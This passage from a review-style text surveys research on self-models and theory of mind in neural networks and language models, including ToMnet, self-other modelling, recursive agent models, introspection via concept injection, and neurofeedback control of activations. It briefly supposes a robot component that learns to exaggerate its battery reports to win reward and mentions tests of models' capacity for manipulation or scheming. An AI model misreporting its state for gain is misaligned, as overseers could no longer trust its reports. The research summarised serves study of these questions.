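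In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more pixels as training went on, while the network with a schema coloured few. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema made its network easier to predict, so the other could colour more pixels with little risk of overlap. The network with the schema might instead have switched off so much of its attention that it left more of the picture for the other to colour. But when both networks had a schema, both eventually coloured more pixels, so a schema doesn't always reduce how much a network colours.

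### Networks that predict their own activations

If learning to predict itself makes a network more regular, other networks should find it easier to predict too. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked for this regularity in networks that classified handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. They gave each network the extra task of predicting the activations of some of its own hidden units. Training then minimised

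L = w꜀L꜀ + (wₛ/n) Σ(âᵢ − aᵢ)².

Here L꜀ is the error in classification, aᵢ is the activation of one of n hidden units, and âᵢ is the network's prediction of it. The weights w꜀ and wₛ set the importance of the two tasks. Training can change the activations as well as the predictions, so a network can reduce its prediction error by making its activations easier to predict. For example, if a prediction is always 10 per cent too high, halving the activation cuts the squared error to a quarter, even though the prediction is still 10 per cent too high.

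Premakumar and colleagues measured simplicity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A weight near zero means that an input has almost no effect on a unit, so a narrow spread around zero suggests that the network relies on fewer connections. The second was the *real log canonical threshold*, which measures how many parameters a network effectively uses. It is lower when many changes to the weights would leave the network's outputs almost the same.

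Both measures were generally lower in networks that predicted themselves, for all three kinds of classification. The second measure usually fell further as self-prediction became more important in training. But it was only an estimate, and Premakumar and colleagues chose the settings for it partly by inspecting graphs. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring either quantity, so the networks they compared had the same structure.

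The simpler networks, meaning those with simpler weights and fewer effective parameters, did not generally perform better. Self-prediction left accuracy on the digits almost unchanged, except in the two smallest networks, which failed to learn the digits properly when self-prediction was weighted too heavily. It improved accuracy slightly on the film reviews but not on the photographs.

It also isn't clear how much these networks learned about themselves. For the digits and reviews, the final layer had to predict the activations of the layer directly below it. Those activations were also its inputs, so it could have predicted them perfectly by copying them. A copy would not let the network predict what it would do with a different picture or review. Premakumar and colleagues compared these networks only with networks that had no extra task, so other extra tasks might have simplified them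 just as much.

If the effect is general, it could matter for an agent with several components. A planner that learned to be more regular might be easier for the hospital robot's supervisor to predict, even if its plans were no better. Farrell and colleagues note that predictability is probably a disadvantage in competition, but components of one robot would normally benefit from it.

### When a self-model is a metarepresentation

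The four-legged robot's model of its body is a self-model, but it is not a metarepresentation, even in the broad sense. The same is true of the hospital robot's model of its own width and turning circle.

Wilterson and Graziano's agent has displays of both its body and its attention. The bottom row of the main grid shows the position of the paddle, which Wilterson and Graziano compare to a simple body schema. The second grid similarly shows the position of the window. By itself, a record that the window is on the left is not a metarepresentation, just as a record of where the paddle is or where a camera points is not.

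The agent gets reliable information about the ball only when the window is over it. An agent that had learned this could use the window's position to predict how well it would represent the ball, and that prediction would be a metarepresentation in the broad sense. The second grid doesn't contain this relation, so the agent has to learn it through training. Wilterson and Graziano call the grid the *descriptive* part of the schema and these learned relations the *predictive* part. They infer that the agents learned some of these relations, because the agents could not have played well otherwise.

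*Illusionism Big and Small* describes the attention schema as an extension of the body schema. It calls a model of attention a second-order representation because attention is itself a cognitive process, but adds that the model need not be an explicit thought about attention. Such a model fits the broad sense of metarepresentation better than the strict one. The hospital robot's representation "my vision program is processing the left side of the picture" describes its attention. "I still represent the corridor as empty because I was not attending to the porter" would come closer to the strict sense, because it includes what the robot represents and treats it as possibly false.

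Premakumar's networks predict activations, which help to represent digits or reviews. The predictions are therefore about representations, but they include only the activations' numerical values, not what those values stand for. They are again metarepresentations only in the broad sense.

The four-legged robot's measure of how much its 15 candidate body models disagree is a metarepresentation in the broad sense, although the body model itself is not. The software uses this measure to regulate learning, by choosing the robot's next movement, and uses the body model to regulate walking. Across the 30 runs, greater disagreement tended to accompany greater error, with a rank correlation of 0.425. The software can't measure the error directly because it has no access to the robot's true shape, so disagreement serves as a rough indicator of how far to trust the models.

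An agent can use a self-model without treating it as something that could be wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people normally can't recognise their own self-model as a model. He says the brain represents the whole person, but the person has no access to the processes that produce this representation, and so experiences its content as simply being a self. He calls such a model *transparent*, because people look through it like clean glass. A phantom limb gives some idea of this, since someone who has lost an arm may still feel it while knowing that it is gone. The four-legged robot's software treats its candidate models as provisional, comparing and replacing them. But the comparison happens outside the models, and none of them represents the robot as having a model of itself.

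## Agents that model other agents

The judges that Farrell and colleagues trained could recognise a typical pattern of attention in another network, but they didn't predict what that network would do next. In 2018, two groups trained neural networks to make such predictions about agents with their own goals. One group built a network that only observed other agents. The other built players that inferred each other's goals during a game and used those inferences to choose their moves.

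### A network that watches

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a three-part network called the ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents it had never encountered. The agents move around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. An agent consumes an object by stepping on it, which ends the episode. The ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move, but no information about the agent's rewards, its program or how far it can see.

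1. The *character net* reads recordings of the agent's past episodes and turns them into a short list of numbers that summarises what the agent is like, such as which object it prefers.
2. The *mental net* reads the current episode so far and summarises the agent's present state, such as which parts of the grid it has already explored.
3. The *prediction net* combines both summaries with the current grid. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the objects it will consume and the squares it will visit.

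Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three parts together on prediction errors, without specifying what the summaries should contain. Because training covered many agents, the network's weights came to store what the agents had in common, and the summaries how each one differed.

Some of the agents planned perfect routes to a favourite object, but a fifth of them incurred a high penalty for every step, so they usually took the closest object. After a single recording of an agent making a long detour to an orange object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from any starting position. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less certain, because the agent might have preferred that object or might just have been avoiding a longer route.

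The most complex agents were neural networks that had learned to visit a "subgoal" square before consuming their preferred object. Some were blind, some could see a five-by-five window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The ToMnet learned to distinguish these kinds by their past behaviour. It also split the memoryless agents into those that followed walls in one direction and those that followed them in the other, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

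Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained versions without one or both summaries. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version gave to a new agent's actual next move, calculated from the published losses. A blind guess among the five possible moves would give 20 per cent.

| What the prediction net receives besides the current grid | Probability given to the actual move (%) |
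|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 |
| Summary of the current episode | 38 |
| Summary of past behaviour | 42 |
| Both summaries | 48 |
| Both, but with the past behaviour of a different agent | 18 |

Both summaries improved the predictions. The last row shows that the network relied heavily on its model of the individual, since its predictions were worse than guessing when it was given the wrong individual's history.

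### Whether the network learned about beliefs

Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes made the four objects swap places when an agent reached the subgoal, to create false beliefs. An agent with a five-by-five window can't see a swap more than two squares away, so it heads back to where it last saw its preferred object, like the character in the false-belief test who looks for something in its old place.

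The ToMnet's input included every swap, even those the agent missed, so it had to distinguish the true layout from whatever was guiding the agent. It largely succeeded, predicting that agents would change course after a nearby swap and mostly carry on as before after a distant one. When the agents had windows of different sizes, it inferred from their past behaviour how far each could see. But it didn't learn a sharp limit, and it still predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's next move.

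A simpler rule could produce most of these predictions. The network might have learned that an agent's next move depends mainly on what is close to it, without learning anything about what the agent takes to be true. The blurred limit fits that rule, and so does the most surprising result, that the ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training included no swaps and therefore no agents acting on beliefs that a swap had made false. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an understanding of representation can arise just from observing competent agents, but a tendency to discount distant objects could arise the same way.

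A test could separate the two explanations by holding distance constant. Suppose two agents stand on the same square after a swap, with the preferred object equally far away and out of view, but only one of them has walked past the object's new position. A network that tracks beliefs should predict different moves for the two agents, while one that relies on distance should predict the same move. Researchers could also create false beliefs in other ways, such as with a misleading signal, where a rule about distance would not help the network predict what the agent does.

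Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained the ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour alone. The ToMnet could then predict that an agent would report the blue object in one square when the ToMnet's own input showed it in another. This prediction is a metarepresentation that includes the content of a mistaken belief, which a confidence score does not.

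It still isn't clear that the network uses beliefs to predict behaviour. It predicts an agent's reported beliefs and its moves through separate outputs, so the predicted move need not depend on the predicted belief. One could test this by altering the internal activity that carries the predicted belief and checking whether the predicted move changes to match. Training also required a record of each agent's beliefs, which Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that observers in the real world rarely have.

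### Inferring a goal by imagining having it

The ToMnet only observes other agents, so it doesn't regulate anything. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested placing it inside an agent that has to work with others, and *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the ToMnet's three parts for agents that cooperate in teams.

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes *self-other modelling*, a method that doesn't need a separate observer. An agent infers another player's goal by finding the goal that would have made it act the same way itself. Its network takes three inputs: the situation, the agent's own goal, and its current estimate of the other player's goal. The agent uses these inputs to choose its own move. To update the estimate, it runs the same network from the other player's position, with the estimated goal in place of its own, and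 adjusts the estimate until the network gives a higher probability to the move the other player actually made.

Suppose the possible goals are to collect orange, cyan or red coins, and the agent initially considers them equally likely for the other player. The agent itself would step left with probability 0.6 if it wanted orange and 0.2 if it wanted either of the others. If the other player steps left, orange becomes three times as likely as either cyan or red. A second move with the same probabilities makes it nine times as likely, so an ideal reasoner would be 82 per cent sure of orange. Self-other modelling approximates this with a series of small adjustments to its estimate of the other player's goal, usually ten per move.

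Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three games for two players who can't communicate. In the coin game, both players receive the same reward:

R = (coins of the first player's colour)² + (coins of the second player's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)².

Each count includes coins collected by either player. A pair earns 32 for collecting four coins of each useful colour, but only 16 if it also collects the four useless coins. A player therefore needs to know its partner's colour as well as its own. Agents with self-other modelling learned to collect more coins of their partner's colour than useless coins, and they earned more than all three rival designs that were not told the partner's goal.

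Two of those rivals also modelled the partner, by learning to predict its next move. Their predictions were right about half the time, yet they collected as many useless coins as coins of the partner's colour. So a model that predicts behaviour fairly well can still leave out what a partner needs to know. A separate network that learned to identify the partner's goal might have done just as well, but none of the rivals had one, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent has to find the goal by imagining itself in the other's place.

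In the competitive recipe game, the players need overlapping ingredients, and there are only enough for one of them to finish. The self-other modeller won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against each rival, which won 15 to 20 per cent, but it lost heavily to a player that received its opponent's true goal. In the door game, one player must stand on a switch to open a door for the other. The modeller's advantage was smaller here, partly because it took longer to infer the goal. It also had to learn both roles before it could use its own behaviour as a guide to its partner's.

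Across the games, the agents' estimates became and stayed correct in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge that the method trains more slowly than competing methods and assumes that the other player is like the agent itself. For example, the hospital robot would stand still for a long time only to recharge, so it might conclude that a resting porter was recharging too. Self-other modelling reverses Carruthers's account of self-knowledge by using the agent's own decision-making to interpret others, so its interpretations reflect the agent's peculiarities.

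Agents can also learn to adapt to a partner without a component designed for it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports tests in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare soup together. With new partners, agents with memory averaged 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with partners of varied ability, and 5.8 if they had trained with only one partner. Agents without memory averaged 1.08. The difference between the two groups with memory fits Nayebi's argument that an agent must remember a distinction when different cases call for different actions. The soup counts alone don't prove that the agents modelled their partners, since varied training could also have taught them habits that work with almost anyone.

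### Models inside models

The porter may be predicting the robot while the robot predicts him. To allow for that, the robot's model of the porter has to contain a model of the robot, which may contain another model of the porter, and so on.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) stops this regress by building the models up from a base level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the effects of other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it is dealing with, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on.

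The computation required grows quickly with depth. Suppose the robot considers three candidate models of the porter, such as one who is in a hurry, one who is tired and one who is new to the hospital. Each candidate may hold any of three models of the robot, which makes nine chains of models. There are 27 chains at depth three and 3⁴ = 81 at depth four. With M candidates at each level and a depth of l, the number of planning problems grows in proportion to Mˡ. Solving every model in the robot's four-level tree would mean solving 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 problems, which would take two minutes at one second each. With ten candidates per level, there would be 10,000 chains at depth four.

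The robot can save work if several branches contain exactly the same model, because it solves that model only once. But the saving shrinks as the agents observe different things and the models diverge. More agents also make the problem harder. If four porters are nearby and each fits one of three models, the robot faces 81 combinations before it considers what any of them thinks about the others. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) notes that an earlier method produced good plans for only five agents in total when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

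Deeper models don't always give better results, even when they require no extra resources. Suppose the robot and the porter are about to meet in a corridor, and at level 0 each keeps to the window side. At every higher level, an agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one level lower, and takes the side it expects the other to leave open.

| Robot's level | Porter's level | Robot's side | Porter's side | Result |
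|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Window | Window | Blocked |
| 1 | 0 | Wall | Window | They pass |
| 1 | 1 | Wall | Wall | Blocked |
| 2 | 1 | Window | Wall | They pass |
| 2 | 0 | Window | Window | Blocked |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 helps the robot if the porter is at level 1 and hurts it if he is at level 0. The robot therefore has to judge how deeply the porter is reasoning. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) allows for this by letting an agent consider all the levels below its own. A rule that everybody must keep left would solve the problem without any models.

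*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* points out that an agent that models others to any fixed depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. An agent with no such limit would have to completely model the other agent's model of it, which leads to a problem of self-reference like the one that prevents any program from determining whether an arbitrary program will halt.

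### Language-model agents told to consider the others

The same difficulty arises when several agents follow the same sensible strategy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies it with a guessing game. Ten language-model agents each propose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't know how many other players there are or what the others guessed.

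If every agent searches in the same way, the group gets stuck. With a target of 123, ten guesses of 12 add up to 120 and ten guesses of 13 add up to 130, so the group alternates between too low and too high. To succeed, the agents have to behave differently from one another, for example with three guessing 13 and seven guessing 12. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

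Riedl gave groups of GPT-4.1 agents one of three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended searching from the midpoint. The second added a persona for each agent, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added instructions to think through what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adapt to complement the group.

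Besides success, Riedl measured how the agents' guesses were related. *Redundancy* is information about the next result that several agents' guesses share. *Synergy* is information about it that the guesses provide only together. For example, if the next result depends on whether two agents guessed on the same side of their usual number, neither guess alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of any three agents predicted whether the group's next total would be high or low.

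With the third prompt, the agents took on more distinct and stable roles, and the guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next result. The guesses had no detectable predictive value with the other two prompts. But the groups given the third prompt did not succeed significantly more often at regulating the outcome.

Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but each was more strongly associated with success when the other was high (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that a group needs both shared direction and complementary roles. The further claim that the third prompt improves performance by increasing synergy has weaker support. Riedl estimates the effect at 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that reaches zero. One of the tests also found significant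 synergy in fewer groups with the third prompt (18 per cent) than with the plain prompt (37 per cent) or personas alone (44 per cent), although a stricter version of the test favoured the third prompt.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the percentage of groups that found the target.

| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and instruction to consider others |
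|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Riedl notes that the three more capable models did better with the second and third prompts than with the plain one. Only the comparison between the second and third prompts isolates the effect of telling agents to consider the others. From the second prompt to the third, success rose slightly for one model and fell for the other three. With about 100 groups for each model and prompt, the two larger falls are borderline and the other differences could easily be chance. The table therefore gives no sign that the instruction helps agents succeed, though newer models might make better use of it.

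Qwen3 agents had particular trouble modelling the others. They could reason in circles without ever producing a guess. For instance, 8 had been too low and 9 too high, which seems impossible to an agent that forgets the others' guesses have changed. Some agents recognised that the others might be adapting but had no way to work out how. One escaped the loop by treating everyone else as constant, which is in effect a level-0 model. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents in the prompt to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

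A designer could also have assigned the roles in advance. If nine agents always guess 12, the tenth can search alone until it guesses 15, which brings the total to 123. Riedl didn't test fixed roles because he was studying how coordination emerges. Without that comparison, the game can't show that agents need models of one another to solve it.

### Testing what a language model understands about beliefs

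Researchers often use short stories and questions to test whether an individual model can work out what somebody else believes, which a group's success in a guessing game doesn't show. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with public weights had improved at general reading comprehension, but that their accuracy on theory-of-mind questions fell as the questions became harder. It concludes that these models lacked the abilities needed for manipulation or scheming, and warns that larger or later models might have them. Falling accuracy is weak evidence that the tested models lacked these abilities, because a model that fails on complicated stories may still manage a simple deception.

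Story tests can also make a model look better than it is. Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks. Suppose a story describes a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and asks what a passer-by thinks is inside. The usual answer is chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the passer-by can see the popcorn, so the right answer becomes popcorn, although the wording of the story barely changes. A model that has learned how such stories normally end will still answer "chocolate". As with the two ToMnet agents on the same square, the test works by separating a belief from the cue that usually accompanies it. Ullman's result concerns models from 2023, so it is a good reason to test current models with altered stories, but not evidence that they would fail.

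Another approach is to make the model act on its understanding. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can bring about a particular belief through planning and action as well as through talk. A model is less likely to pass such a test by completing a familiar story, because it has to find out what the other party lacks and choose how to supply it. The tests are also closer to regulation, since the model has to control another agent's state of mind.

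### Other agents and one's own components

An agent's components can model one another in much the same ways that agents do. A component that predicts what the arbitrator will choose has the same kind of task as a player that predicts its partner. The summing agent that never left its junction failed because its components did not account for one another, just as Riedl's groups got stuck when every agent searched as if it were alone.

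One difference between separate agents and the parts of a single agent is how much access they have to each other's models. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* assumes that agents can neither observe nor directly change each other's models, and can influence each other only through the world they share. The hospital robot and the porter are in that position, but the robot's supervisor can read the planner's current goal from memory and replace it. If the planner and the battery manager can read each other's plans, they don't need 81 chains of guesses to decide when to dock.

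Samsonovich and De Jong (2003), in *Meta-Cognitive Architecture for Team Agents*, extended this kind of access to separate agents. Two simulated agents had to spell a word with letters scattered around an area. Crossing a bridge in the area turned an agent into its mirror image. After one agent crossed, some of the letters looked reversed, and it inferred that it had been flipped. It then sent its surprise and its explanation to its partner, which stored them as the sender's mental states. The agents used the same format for messages within an agent and between agents, so neither had to infer what the other was thinking. Samsonovich and De Jong point out that this implies absolute trust and sincerity.

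If the planner is a neural network, the supervisor can read every activation and still not know which ward the planner is heading for. It might then do better to learn to predict the planner's behaviour by watching it, as the ToMnet does with unfamiliar agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped that such observers would help people understand artificial agents whose inner workings are open to inspection but hard to interpret.

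The other difference is that the porter's goals matter in their own right, while the battery manager's goal matters only because the robot needs charge to do its work. An engineer can therefore lower the priority of the battery manager's goal whenever that helps the robot as a whole. A robot that knows the porter always steps aside could use that knowledge to keep out of his way or to get to the lift first every time, and both would count as successful prediction. In the recipe game, Raileanu's agents inferred their opponents' goals to beat them.

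This difference shrinks if each component learns from its own reward. A battery manager rewarded only for charge could learn to exaggerate how empty the battery is, because that would get it to the dock more often. The supervisor could still read its messages, but would have to consider what the manager stands to gain from them, as it would with messages from an unfamiliar agent.

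## Language models that report on and control their internal states

If the hospital robot's planner were a language model, it could report to the supervisor in plain English that it was unsure of a route. The supervisor would then have to judge whether that report depended on anything inside the planner. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of doubt and of AI systems, so they can produce plausible statements about themselves without using any information about their own states. Researchers have tried to distinguish such statements from reports that do depend on internal states by comparing a model with an outside observer, and by changing a model's internal activity to see whether its reports change too.

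### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model with special access to itself should predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In one task, a model completes the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its completion would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model can't answer by completing the phrase again, because the question asks for a property of the completion, and it has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

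Before fine-tuning, or further training, most models predicted their own behaviour no better than a rule of always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of question that neither had trained on. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Training on more examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after the first 10,000.

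The models also seemed to have information about answers they would give only occasionally. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70 per cent. Training had covered only each model's most likely answers, yet in one test it reduced the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A model trained to predict another model's answers still had an average error of 21.3 points.

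In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might internally work out that it would write "Fuji" and then extract the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict how long their responses would be, who the main character of their story would be, or whether their film review would be favourable. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

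In self-simulation, the model would apply its ordinary processing to an imagined question, much as Proust's student tests her memory by trying to recall a name. This doesn't require a stored self-model. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can have better access to its own short answers than an outsider has, but weak evidence that it represents itself.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed models' internal states directly. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models up to Opus 4.1 (2025). These models process text in layers, and each layer reads and updates a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The experiment, called *concept injection*, has four steps.

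1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record the numbers at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average numbers for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for dust.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer while the model processes the question and answers.

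To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and then identify the concept. The report had to come first because a model that had already written "dust" could have inferred the injection from its own text.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word, and only then reported the injection.

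Weak injections usually produced no report, while strong ones took over the answer. A strong injection of "vegetables" made the model reply that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but most trials failed even at those strengths. In one failed trial, the model denied any injected thought and then mentioned the injected concept, a calm ocean.

An injection might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", and the same injections did not produce more "yes" answers. An injection might also have made the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

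The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. Further training after the initial learning from text also mattered, since models without it did no better than chance. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

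### Detecting a disturbance and identifying it

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and stopped the injection before the model produced its answer, so the pattern could not push it directly towards particular words. It reports that models can still detect the earlier injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a study by Rivera and Africa in which a Qwen model detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. But they had trained the model for this task, and such training may create a special-purpose detector instead of revealing a general ability.

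Detection rates also depend on which answers researchers count. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) excludes garbled and irrelevant answers from its rates because they provide no evidence about introspection. If 100 injections produce 50 usable answers, and 20 of those report an injection, the detection rate is 40 per cent among usable answers but 20 per cent across all trials. A strong injection can therefore have a high detection rate even if it usually makes the model incoherent.

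A more serious criticism, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes to Lederman and Mahowald, is that models detect a disturbance but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word. This doesn't fully explain the results for Opus 4.1, because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model identified the concept correctly, and a model that always guessed the same word would be right for at most one concept in 50. But the criticism fits his tests with random patterns, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 such trials, though only when the patterns were stronger than the concept injections that worked best.

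Even accurate detection may not involve metarepresentation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* asks whether the model represents its own state or merely responds to an irregularity and reports it. In the second case, the detection would resemble a conflict signal. Lindsey accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that the models represent their own states as states.

### Learning to control a score

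Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted *neurofeedback* to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. In neurofeedback, people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. For a language model, the measurement is a weighted sum of its activations, and the set of weights defines a *direction* in the model's activity. For example, if two activations are 3 and 1 and their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. This is above a threshold of 2, so the sentence that produced these activations gets label 1.

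The researchers gave a model a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, along with their labels, but did not explain how they had calculated them. The model then had to do one of three things:

- label a new sentence (*reporting*);
- write a sentence whose activations would earn a given label (*explicit control*);
- shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence that the researchers had chosen (*implicit control*).

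The model's reports on its activations became more accurate as it received more examples. They were most accurate for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. Among directions with less clear meanings, they were more accurate for those along which the activations varied more. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their internal activity.

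The researchers measured control by comparing the model's scores when it aimed for label 1 with its scores when it aimed for label 0. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. For example, if the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the spread is 0.3, d is 2. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control, so much of the effect came from the sentences the models wrote. Control was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers.

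Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can do well on these tasks without access to its activations. If the sentences labeled 1 describe kind actions, the model can write another sentence about kindness, as could anyone else who had read the examples. The paper raises a similar concern about implicit control.

In one study, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score calculated from its activations, which it was told to make as high as possible. In some sessions, the score rewarded activations typical of positive sentences. In others, it rewarded the opposite or was random. For sentences about sentiment, the activations drifted in the positive direction under all three kinds of feedback. Some comparisons showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent across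 four models and three sets of sentences.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested the objection directly. They let one model, the *writer*, choose sentences to raise or lower a score calculated from the activations of another model, the *subject*. In some sessions, the same model was both. They predicted each pair's effect on the score as

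effect ≈ m + a + b,

where m is the average effect for pairs of different models, a is the writer's skill relative to the average, and b is how easily the subject's scores move. If m is 6, a is 10 and b is 2, the predicted effect is 18 points. A model that moved its own score by 24 points would then have a 6-point advantage that might come from access to itself.

The experiment covered 42 scores, most chosen to have no obvious relation to the text. None of the five models tested moved its own scores significantly more than it moved other models' scores. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, but it moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Success in this task therefore doesn't show that a model is using information about its own activations.

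Baldelli and colleagues then tested ten models on a fixed sentence. They compared real scores with random ones, and instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it. Seven models showed no control. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scores under the two instructions differed by up to 2 points in the intended direction. Smaller models from two of the same families, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, showed no such difference. Some recent models can therefore use feedback to control their activations, but only slightly.

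Models have more control over a concept when the instruction names it. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, though even with that instruction they represented it more strongly than usual. A named concept gives the model much more information than a score does, but simply having the word in the prompt may account for part of the effect.

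There is also some evidence that models' reports depend on their internal states and not only on the text they read. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma and Llama models examples labelled by which of the models' internal beliefs was dominant, then changed the internal states directly. If the models had been labelling only the text, this change should not have affected their labels. The paper reports a causal link between the states and the labels, which it describes as preliminary evidence of monitoring.

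### A shared workspace inside the model

Concepts that a model can name turn out to have an unusual role in its processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a Claude model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change at one layer affects the model's final layer:

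J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

Here h(t) is the list of activations at the chosen layer for position t in the text, and h_final(t′) is the list at the final layer for the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the result by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction in the chosen layer for each word in the vocabulary.

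Averaging matters because an activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one prompt. A representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely after a question about legs, but not in most other contexts. The average keeps the words that a representation makes more likely across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the model's activity that consists of a small number of these directions.

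They then swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activity unchanged.

| Swap | Task | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer to rugby | Name the sport you thought of | "Soccer" becomes "Rugby" |
| Spider to ant | Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | 8 becomes 6 |
| France to China | Name the country's capital, language or continent | The answer becomes the one for China |
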